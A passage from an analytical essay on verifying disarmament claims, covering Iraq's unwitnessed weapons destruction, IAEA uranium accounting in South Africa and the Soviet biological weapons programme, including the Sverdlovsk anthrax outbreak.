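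They also objected that the PTB had not collected its own samples, as it had announced it would. The samples it measured came from the surface, away from the supposed centre of the explosion, and the PTB itself had judged them inadequate. The objection is fair and greatly weakens the result. If the samples had one chance in five of revealing a real test, finding nothing would lower the probability of a test only from 0.1 to about 0.08. Karlsch's claim remains improbable mainly because of the missing uranium, and the soil measurements add little evidence for or against it.

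The test was still worth doing, because a positive result would have been much more informative. Highly enriched uranium at the right depth would have been very hard to explain by rumour, faulty memory or an elderly witness's wish to have been near important events. Other laboratories could also have repeated the measurement, whereas nobody can interview Grothmann again. To make a negative result equally persuasive, investigators would have to locate the centre of the explosion, sample it at several depths, and agree with Karlsch beforehand on what traces the device he described should have left.

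In 2015 a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe published an analysis of uranium from Heisenberg's reactor experiments, including a cube from Haigerloch. The uranium contained only the minute traces of plutonium found in natural uranium, so it had never been inside a working reactor. This independently confirms what the physicists said about their results, but it doesn't show whether they were sorry to fail. To establish that, historians would need a private statement from before August 1945 in which one of the physicists admitted to slowing the work. The closest they have is Reiche's message, which passed through at least two people before it reached an American official.

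## Iraq's destroyed weapons, and why South Africa was believed

Iraq and South Africa both built secret weapons, destroyed them without outside witnesses and later had to prove that none remained. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but few governments believed it, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. South Africa took apart its nuclear weapons in 1990 and 1991 and disclosed them in March 1993. International inspectors had accepted its account by that September.

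### The burden on Iraq

Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. By January 1991 it also had biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to declare its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, according to UNMOVIC (2003), the UN inspection body just before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors would then verify the declarations and supervise the destruction of everything the resolution banned. The Council could lift economic sanctions only after that. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for nuclear weapons, and a new body called UNSCOM for the rest.

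Iraq therefore had the burden of proof, and sanctions would continue until the inspectors were convinced. That burden would have been fairly easy to meet if inspectors had supervised the destruction, because an inspector who has counted bombs and watched technicians cut them up doesn't need records or recollections afterwards.

Iraq gave up this advantage within a few months. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) describes how, drawing partly on Iraqi officials' later statements. In 1991 Iraq declared its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and removed banned equipment. In early July Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered his staff to destroy weapons, missiles, and stocks of chemical and biological agents, which they did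 over the summer with no inspectors present. Iraqi officials later said they had kept some weapons for about two months because they thought the country's survival was at risk, and had then wanted to get rid of anything that might "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". They also said they had destroyed most of the documents.

Iraq destroyed its biological weapons too, but it went on hiding the programme that had produced them. It turned Al Hakam, its main factory for anthrax and other biological agents, into a civilian plant.

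### A defection and a chicken farm

By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of the biological programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale but falsely claimed that it had never put them into weapons. In early August Kamel fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of research papers, plans, photographs and videotapes from his chicken farm. It made new declarations in 1996 and 1997.

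Kamel told UN officials in Jordan that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. He was largely right, and he had little reason to protect the government he had just fled. But his defection had shown the inspectors how much Iraq was still hiding. Iraq had denied the biological programme for four years and then admitted to it in stages, each time after its previous account had become impossible to defend. It had also said that most of the documents were gone, then produced boxes of them. UNMOVIC thought the farm papers gave considerable insight into the programmes but were not a complete record. They also made Iraq harder to believe when it later said it had nothing more to hand over.

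### Counting what was no longer there

Inspectors tried to check the destruction by material accounting. They added up what Iraq had bought or made, then subtracted what it had used, what the 1991 bombing had destroyed and what Iraq had destroyed under supervision. The remainder should have equalled what Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. But UNSCOM found it very hard to establish how much Iraq had destroyed in secret, and when.

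For bombs and warheads, teams could dig up the disposal sites and count the pieces. On 7 March 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq was re-excavating a site that earlier inspectors had considered too dangerous to investigate fully, and had so far found eight complete bombs as well as fragments. Counting a part that each bomb has only one of gives a minimum for the number destroyed. But even if that count matched Iraq's figure, Iraq might have filled other bombs that it never declared.

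Liquids were harder to account for. A soil sample can show that somebody poured anthrax onto the ground, but it gives little idea of how much. According to a March 2005 report carried by Fox News, Iraq said it had made about 8,300 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it at Al Hakam. UN experts confirmed that Iraq had dumped anthrax there, but also found evidence that it had made roughly 6,800 litres more than it declared.

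Inspectors could estimate production from how much growth medium (nutrients for bacteria) Iraq had obtained and how long its fermenters had been available. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, written by the team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reports that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC could reconcile these quantities with Iraq's declarations. UNSCOM had also sampled equipment at a vaccine plant that Iraq had declared as a source of botulinum toxin, and found anthrax consistent with the strain in Iraq's weapons programme in two fermenters and a storage tank.

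Iraq might have kept the missing 6,800 litres of anthrax, destroyed them somewhere else, or, if the inspectors' estimate was wrong, never made them. Digging at Al Hakam could not show which was true, because the missing anthrax would not be there in any of the three cases.

UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names of the people who had done the work, because they could have said what happened to it. It then checked Iraq's list for omissions against its own database. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians for its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC had the names of more than 325 people who had done research or held responsible positions in production at a single establishment. UNMOVIC wanted to interview such people in private and suggested that Iraq insist that they agree.

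### The last declaration

UN inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council demanded a new declaration from Iraq in resolution 1441. Iraq submitted it on 7 December. The Congressional Research Service (2003) records that the chief inspectors judged it inadequate on 19 December. In four reports between January and March, they said that Iraq was cooperating well on process but had not provided substantive evidence that it had disarmed. Speaking for UNMOVIC, Blix told the Council that a country with such a highly developed administrative system should be able to produce more documents.

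UNMOVIC's document of 6 March 2003 sorted the unresolved issues, of which there were about 100, into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each. Most concerned weapons from before 1991. Iraq had declared no banned activity for the four years without inspections, so UNMOVIC had nothing to count and had to verify that nothing had happened. It asked for the employment records of former weapons staff from 1998 onwards. It also asked for the names of foreign suppliers, which Iraq had not properly given for almost 500 imports of missile parts and equipment. These were sensible ways to test Iraq's claim, because a revived programme would have needed both scientists and equipment. UNMOVIC acknowledged that even full answers might not bring certainty.

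The clear violations inspectors had found by then concerned missiles. Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 missile to a range of 183 kilometres, above the limit of 150, and began destroying its stock on 1 March. The inspectors also ruled that Iraq's chambers for casting large solid-fuel rocket motors were banned, and supervised their destruction. They had detected no banned chemical or biological work since 1998. They had also searched for underground factories, in some places with ground-penetrating radar, and found none. Blix said, in remarks carried by CNN (2003), that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. More visits to the wrong buildings would hardly have raised the chance of finding a hidden stockpile.

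In February, five weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC head Hans Blix warned the Council not to conclude that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he did not rule out that they did. If they did not exist, he said, "credible evidence to that effect should be presented".

### The anthrax beside the palace

The CIA-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) had much better access than the UN inspectors because foreign armies occupied Iraq and held many of its scientists. It concluded that Iraq's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", but that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. So Iraq was telling the truth when it said it had no chemical or biological weapons, but it could not truthfully have said that it no longer wanted any. The group's main report is dated 30 September 2004, and addenda followed in March 2005.

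The missing anthrax now had a probable explanation. Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who had run Al Hakam, told her interrogators that her staff had removed some of it in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. Rod Barton, a former UN inspector who took part in the interrogations, said the order to destroy all biological agents arrived in July. Taha's staff deactivated the anthrax with chemicals and dumped it on land within sight of the palace and surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks.

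When Iraq admitted to the biological programme in 1995, the people who knew about this disposal decided not to declare it. They feared their own government more than the inspectors, because it might learn that somebody had poured anthrax onto the ground beside one of Saddam's palaces. Taha and other officials said for years that the extra anthrax had never existed, and in early 2003 she still kept silent. The survey group thought this deception had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account. In the report that Fox News carried, Barton admitted that the inspectors had recognised the lie but misjudged the reason for it.

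The survey group could not establish how senior the officials who knew about the undeclared disposals were. It had evidence that the official responsible for biological weapons under Kamel knew, but he denied it. If Saddam's ministers did not know, even a minister who wanted to tell the UN everything would have signed a false declaration.

Taha was a prisoner when she gave this account and had an obvious interest in saying that the anthrax was gone. But she was also admitting to years of lying, and she named a place where others could test the soil. The UN inspection agency called her disclosure perhaps the most significant new information about the biological programme and suggested taking samples there.

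Witnesses described other disposals. One scientist said Iraq had destroyed three tonnes of anthrax at Al Aziziyah. An assistant to Taha had told UN inspectors in 1997 that he had emptied tanks of anthrax into the desert north of Baghdad. The three accounts do not confirm one another because they describe different places and batches.

The survey group found neither hidden anthrax nor proof that Iraq had destroyed all its anthrax, and thought there was only a very small chance that any had survived until 2003. Looters had stripped several sites before its teams arrived, and at one research centre it found piles of burned documents and equipment that suggested organised destruction. These losses weakened the search despite the group's access. But hidden stockpiles would have had guards, drivers and managers, many with good reason to talk to the occupiers, and nobody led the searchers to a stockpile.

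### How missing proof became proof of possession

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on these errors in March 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* treats the analysts' suspicion that Iraq still had weapons as reasonable, because Iraq had used them before, had successfully hidden its programmes and had failed to account for stocks it had declared. But the commission found that over time this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts then "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

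The Security Council, like the analysts, put the burden of proof on Iraq, in Resolution 687. But the Council could keep sanctions in place because Iraq had not proved that it had disarmed, without deciding whether the weapons existed. An analyst has to estimate whether they exist, and missing proof may reveal little about that.

Suppose an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that Iraq kept its weapons and that it destroyed them. A government that kept its weapons will fail to prove their destruction perhaps 95 times in 100, and one that destroyed them in front of inspectors will fail perhaps 5 times in 100. If those are the only two possibilities, missing proof raises the probability of possession from 0.5 to 0.95. But a government that destroyed its weapons in secret and burned the papers will also fail, perhaps 90 times in 100. If secret destruction is the only alternative to possession,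 missing proof raises the probability only to about 0.51. Iraq had given this second account since the 1990s, but the analysts reasoned as if any destruction would have taken place in front of inspectors. In an interview that PBS broadcast about the commission's report, one speaker said that nobody in the whole period had asked whether Iraq might actually have destroyed the material.

The analysts also discounted evidence that contradicted their view. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and were made from the same material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but analysts called this a cover story. The commission said the analysts' theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

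When the UN inspectors found nothing, analysts should have become somewhat less sure that Iraq had weapons. An analyst who was 90 per cent sure beforehand, and who gave the inspectors an even chance of finding any weapons that existed, should still have been about 82 per cent sure afterwards. Anyone who took the empty search as further proof of Iraqi concealment would not have lowered the figure at all.

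Another error concerned biological factories on trucks. Iraqi officials had told UNSCOM that they seriously considered building them in the late 1980s but rejected the idea as impractical. By 2003 several governments had told UNMOVIC that such trucks existed. UNMOVIC found their reports "reasonably consistent" but had no direct access to the people who made the original claims. According to the WMD Commission, virtually all of the American information on the trucks came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The survey group found no evidence of the trucks. The governments' agreement was therefore weak evidence unless they had separate sources, and UNMOVIC could not check whether they did.

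The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the 1991 war. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq did have one, and that it was much further along than any of them had thought. They had wrongly treated a lack of evidence for a programme as evidence that there was none, and the mistake made them reluctant to reason that way again.

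The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a British inquiry chaired by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found a similar overreaction to earlier errors in British assessments. It concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks, if any, of chemical or biological weapons fit for use (Los Angeles Times, 2004). It also criticised the reliance on doubtful informants (Arms Control Association). By then the British had withdrawn several claims, including one that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

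Better reasoning would not have cleared Iraq. The commission thought that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt work and destroy stocks, and that doubts would have remained even if an American spy had reached one of them. But it thought the agencies should have said how little evidence they had. A fair estimate in early 2003 might still have been, with low confidence, that Iraq more likely than not had some chemical or biological weapons.

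### South Africa's uranium

South Africa began secret work on nuclear explosives in 1971, supposedly for mining, and in 1974 the prime minister redirected it towards a nuclear deterrent. By November 1989, when the government decided to stop, it had completed six devices and made the uranium core of a seventh. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk gave a written order to dismantle them all. By 6 September 1991 the armaments corporation, Armscor, had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. Ten days later South Africa signed an agreement allowing IAEA inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty required.

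South Africa declared its uranium to the IAEA but did not mention the bombs. The declaration included hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which SIPRI (2020), a Swedish peace research institute, describes as the first official indication of a weapons programme. Most analysts had already assumed that one existed. The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had made.

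The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the inspectors' method. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part without creating or destroying any uranium-235, so the uranium-235 entering the plant must equal the total in the enriched product, the depleted uranium and any losses. When the inspectors calculated the two amounts for the Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made the weapon-grade uranium, the amounts did not match.

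A small error in measuring the depleted uranium can produce a large gap. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the depleted uranium is 0.40 per cent uranium-235, about 312 kilograms must have gone into the enriched product. If it is really 0.45 per cent, the product contains only about 262 kilograms. The difference of 50 kilograms is twice what the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This difficulty arose in South Africa, which had measured its enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, because the managers thought the material was worth very little.

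The inspectors therefore used a second method, which did not depend on the depleted uranium. They worked out how much weapon-grade uranium the plant could have made from records of its electricity use, when each stage ran, and what material went in and came out. The IAEA required countries to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Plant staff had kept them to run the machinery and control costs, long before the government agreed to inspections. A forger would have had to make thousands of entries consistent across fifteen years.

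*The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) gives the results of both checks. Inspectors had made four more visits and examined many thousands of records. By consulting South African officials and re-examining records from particular periods when the plant was running or shut down, they had reduced the gap to a size that ordinary measurement uncertainty could explain. They also found that the declared amount of weapon-grade uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Neither report gives the size of the gap before or after this work, so outsiders have to trust the IAEA's judgment that it had become small enough.

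### What the inspectors missed in 1992

In 1992 the inspectors also asked to see a military range at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert. They found a metal building there that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They took environmental samples and reported no evidence of a nuclear test. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for that purpose, and the 1992 report does not mention them.

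The Atomic Energy Corporation also told the inspectors about a coastal site near Mossel Bay that it had once chosen for a research reactor. Nothing had been built there, so they did not visit. In 1993 they learned that the weapons programme had planned to use the reactor to produce plutonium and tritium. The 1992 inspection was thus a good way to look for undeclared uranium but not for a former weapons programme.

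De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to check. A week earlier he had ordered the destruction of the programme's technical documents, and officials finished the day before he spoke. The government had a legitimate reason to destroy these papers, which described how to build a bomb, although the timing alone looks very suspicious. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and photographs. They asked South Africa to keep the archive records for three months, in case they had further questions, and then to destroy those too. Destroying the design information also removed some evidence about how far the programme had gone.

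The inspectors could still trace the uranium by comparing Armscor's records of dismantling the uranium parts with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. They concluded that all the weapon-grade uranium supplied for the bombs had come back. They also interviewed the main staff and checked what they said against programme records. For the other components, the inspectors had only short handwritten lists of what technicians had taken out of the deliverable weapons. They compared these lists with logbooks from when the weapons were built, and found that identification numbers on the surviving parts matched.

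In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the two Vastrap shafts with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs inside them. The IAEA and South Africa had agreed in advance that a shaft would count as useless if repairing it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. This was the kind of destruction that resolution 687 had required of Iraq, with a stated test and outsiders present.

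Several questions remained open. Neither organisation had recorded the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme, which they regarded as ordinary metal. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the experimental devices or of the first device, which was built for a demonstration test. In 1992 South Africa had refused to show the shipping papers for some imported uranium, to protect its suppliers. A second enrichment plant, designed to make low-enriched reactor fuel, still had an unexplained gap in its uranium-235 balance, and the inspectors had given it lower priority.

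The inspectors stated their conclusions cautiously, writing that the declared amounts were "consistent with" the evidence and that they had found no indication of remaining sensitive components. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article by three IAEA officials in the agency's bulletin, describes the work. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to give South Africa the agency's fullest assurance, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By then the IAEA had been inspecting the country for nearly two decades.

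### Motive, access, records and earlier lies

South Africa's missing records did less harm than Iraq's because they covered less important items. A bomb of the South African type needs tens of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, so once inspectors had accounted for the uranium, an undocumented casing or detonator mattered little. Iraq's missing records covered the anthrax and the filled bombs themselves. Even a perfect count of the anthrax would have given less assurance than a count of uranium, because a small surviving culture is enough to grow more.

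Iraq's nuclear programme shows how much the material matters. Iraq had denied that programme too, yet while UNSCOM still had many unresolved disarmament issues in other fields, the IAEA (2003) reported that by December 1998 it had none in the nuclear field. Even so, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which suggests that they gave Iraq's past deception more weight than the IAEA's accounting.

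The two governments also had different reasons to be open. De Klerk's government had decided to give up its weapons before it joined the treaty, and it benefited from proving that it had done so. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) notes that the government invited the IAEA to every site connected with the programme. Inspectors could also choose other places to visit. Iraq had a strong reason to prove that it had disarmed, because it needed sanctions lifted. But Saddam regarded Iran as his main enemy and hoped to rearm later, so he had less reason to reveal how weak he was or where his scientists worked. By early 2003 Iraq was letting inspectors into sites almost everywhere, but visiting more buildings could not make up for the missing explanations.

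South Africa had also deceived the inspectors, and admitted it only in 1993. The admission did little damage to its credibility, partly because De Klerk made it before anyone had exposed him, and partly because it did not change the amount of uranium South Africa had declared. The figures that inspectors had been checking for over a year still held. Iraq usually corrected its account only after inspectors or a defector had left it little choice. Its corrections often revealed materials or activities it had previously denied, so each one gave inspectors a reason to expect another.

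By the end, inspectors could learn almost nothing from Iraq's denials, because Iraq had denied having biological weapons both when it had them and when it didn't. The Soviet government's false denial of its own biological weapons programme had sounded just like a true one. Another denial from Taha in 2003 would have been worthless. If she had instead told inspectors about Radwaniyah, they would have had one more reason to distrust Iraq's earlier declarations, but they could have tested soil from beside the palace for anthrax.

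## The Soviet biological weapons programme and a denial that was false

The Soviet Union lied for years when it said it had no biological weapons. Iraq made the same claim in 2003, and few governments believed it, although it was true. The Soviet programme was by far the largest ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and governments that suspected it existed could not prove it. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but nobody outside Russia has been able to establish that it fully did.

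### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by 1972. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, with inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but allows work on dangerous organisms for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines. The convention has never had inspectors, and UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) calls verification its "elusive" layer. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council,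 where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran parts of it, as did Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation created in 1973 that did weapons research under cover of medical work. The programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight were factories that would start making weapons only when a major war seemed near, so an inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons.

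Soviet officials had reason to doubt that the Americans had stopped. After November 1969, American intelligence used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials in Washington ended the deception in 1971, before the treaty was signed. Soviet intelligence never found a place where such work could be going on. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. But the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that the deception may have led to a large expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence of what Soviet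 leaders believed in 1971.

### Tainted meat

In April and May 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million east of the Ural Mountains. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. American officials said the victims had breathed in spores from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet journals attributed the deaths to handling infected animals or eating their meat.

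The Soviet explanation was believable. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution of 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. During the outbreak, newspapers and posters had warned people about uninspected meat, and officials had burned meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. A historian who found only these posters and newspapers would have had authentic records from the time that pointed to the wrong cause.

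The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson asked repeatedly to bring independent scientists to the city. In 1986 the Soviet authorities invited him to Moscow instead, to talk to four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal. They attributed 79 cases to eating meat and 17 to skin contact. Meselson and three colleagues who took part in those meetings thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted evidence from autopsies and the pattern of cases.

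They were right to ask for more, because they had not seen the city, the patients' records or any relatives of the dead. The visit should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Suppose that doctors chosen by the government would have given a convincing account of tainted meat 95% of the time if the meat was the cause, and 80% of the time if the government was hiding an accident. Someone who had thought an accident as likely as not would then lower its probability only from 50% to about 46%.

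### Where the victims were on 2 April

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead, with their addresses, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. The team compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as survivors or their families, to find out where each person had been before falling ill.

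They knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. They mapped where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 57 of the locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long. Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory, was at the strip's northern end. Another three patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip.

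Five patients who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area helped establish the date. They had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to the laboratory, starting on Monday 2 April, and gone home each evening. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip from the north only on 2 April, for most of the day. During the rest of April, fewer than 2 per cent of readings at the city's airport showed wind from that direction.

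Livestock had died in six villages farther south, up to 50 kilometres away, all on the same line. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, after the first person fell ill, although other papers mention a sheep slaughtered in late March. In one village, where seven sheep and a cow died or were slaughtered, the owners said nobody had caught anthrax. Both facts fit poorly with the official explanation, under which animals should have fallen ill before people, and the people living closest to them should have been at particular risk.

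Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies during the outbreak had published evidence that the victims inhaled the spores. Together with the map, this is overwhelming evidence against tainted meat, though the researchers could not explain why nobody under 24 had developed the inhaled form of the disease. One objection was that a leak from the laboratory should have killed far more people close to it. The researchers replied that a cloud widens as it drifts, so the number of people it infects falls more slowly with distance than its concentration does.

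The wind readings came from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, so outsiders had lacked information about the victims, not the weather. Meselson might have drawn much the same map in the 1980s if he had had the names, addresses and workplaces of the dead, and the notes of the doctors who had examined them. The KGB had taken the official records, but the graves remained, and some families still remembered where their husbands and fathers had worked.

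*Anthrax probe points to military lab*, in The Moscow Times, quoted Meselson as calling the results "definitive proof". The results do prove where the spores came from, but not what the laboratory was doing with them. Officials there said in the early 1990s that they had been developing a vaccine in 1979, which the treaty allowed, and that they knew of no escape. A government might also lie about a fatal accident just to avoid embarrassment. The map showed that the government had lied about the meat, but it took evidence from people who had worked in the weapons programme to establish that it existed.

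### The defectors

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British intelligence agencies had a good deal of evidence of a Soviet programme, and in 1984 the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of having one. But Pasechnik could describe the work from the inside, and his account persuaded President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher to confront the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Spectator (1993) said that no British newspaper or magazine had printed Pasechnik's name before.

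Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo papers that researchers obtained in 2006 show that he knew about it, and that the leadership had been discussing it since November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems". *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes some of these papers, in which the leaders debated how to keep the programme hidden after the Western protests. According to Leitenberg, Soviet military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, so even a truthful statement from Gorbachev might have left out a great deal.

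A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief. He told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Nobody has confirmed this. The accident happened at a military laboratory and Alibek worked on the civilian side of the programme, so he was probably repeating what others had told him. He is a much better witness to the deception of foreign visitors in 1991, because he took part in it.

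Defectors have reason to exaggerate, since the governments that take them in want secrets. Curveball, for example, invented his story that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trucks. Pasechnik named buildings and described what was in them. Inspectors who visited some of those buildings found his descriptions accurate, so it was reasonable to trust him about places they had not seen. Advocates of whistleblower schemes for AI hope to get information that can be checked in the same way, without anyone having to flee.

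### Visits to laboratories with two uses

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. The governments had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Officials at one institute kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming that the rooms were under quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted to research on a dangerous virus, but their superiors contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's own institute said that suspicious equipment was for agricultural use. The visitors left convinced that the programme was real, but they had found nothing that would have proved it to a sceptic.

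Most of what the inspectors saw had a possible civilian use, because vaccine makers also need sealed rooms and large production equipment to grow dangerous organisms. If, for example, 90 per cent of weapons sites and 60 per cent of legitimate ones had such rooms and equipment, finding them at a site would raise the probability of weapons work there only from 0.5 to 0.6.

A Soviet team faced the same difficulty when it visited four American sites in December 1991. Three had belonged to the abandoned American programme, and the team saw decaying bunkers, old production equipment and derelict lines for filling weapons. It claimed that the United States had only mothballed its programme. The accusation was convenient for Moscow, but no one could tell from the ruins alone whether the Americans had stopped for good or suspended the work.

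The new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that, according to the KGB, military work had caused the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he was then the regional Communist Party chief. But the chairman of his own committee for biological disarmament then publicly doubted that the infection had come from the laboratory. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but Leitenberg writes that he did neither. New defectors reported that the work was continuing, and in September Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain that promised inspections.

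Under this agreement, often called the trilateral process, inspectors visited four civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, including one they had already seen in 1991. They saw hardened buildings and safety measures far beyond what the sites' current work required. This was good evidence of the sites' past purpose, but much weaker evidence about whether the weapons work had stopped. Visits could last only two days, and the rules defined each site by its legal boundary, so inspectors could not follow evidence into a neighbouring institute.

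Inspectors also needed a full Russian account of the old programme, so that they could check each site, team and piece of equipment against it. Russia's presentation in October 1994 fell far short of this. Russia also kept foreigners out of the military laboratories, for which Biopreparat had partly served as a front. A country that had stopped might still refuse access to protect legitimate defence work, so the refusal doesn't prove that Russia was continuing. But a surviving programme was most likely to be in those laboratories, so finding nothing at other sites could do little to show that Russia had stopped.

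The process also caused problems for the Western governments. Russia demanded visits in return, and its inspectors went to American pharmaceutical sites. Two of these belonged to Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The company's anger helped turn the American drug industry against proposals to add inspections to the treaty. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for wearing down the talks until they ended in 1996. But Western leaders also had more pressing business with Russia, and the last letter in the process, from the Russian foreign minister, went unanswered.

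Better evidence about the civilian institutes came from programmes in which the United States and the European Union paid to convert them to peaceful work. These programmes gave outsiders continuing access, which Leitenberg thinks provided assurance that the converted institutes were doing legitimate research. Keeping up a cover story is much harder when visitors return repeatedly and can see how staff and money are used than when they come for a two-day tour.

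### A dispute that is still open

*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) is the fullest history, based on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified Western files. It establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet denial was false, but it also finds that the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that the programme had ended. In 2014 three major military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

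The State Department warned in its annual report on arms control compliance in April 2025 that Russian research raised concerns about the country's adherence to the treaty, according to The Washington Times (2025). Russia rejects such findings, and its foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition for a "lack of any conclusive evidence", as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* similarly said the 2020 edition offered little evidence. The Soviet record justifies starting with more suspicion of Russia, but it can't show what happens in the closed laboratories today.

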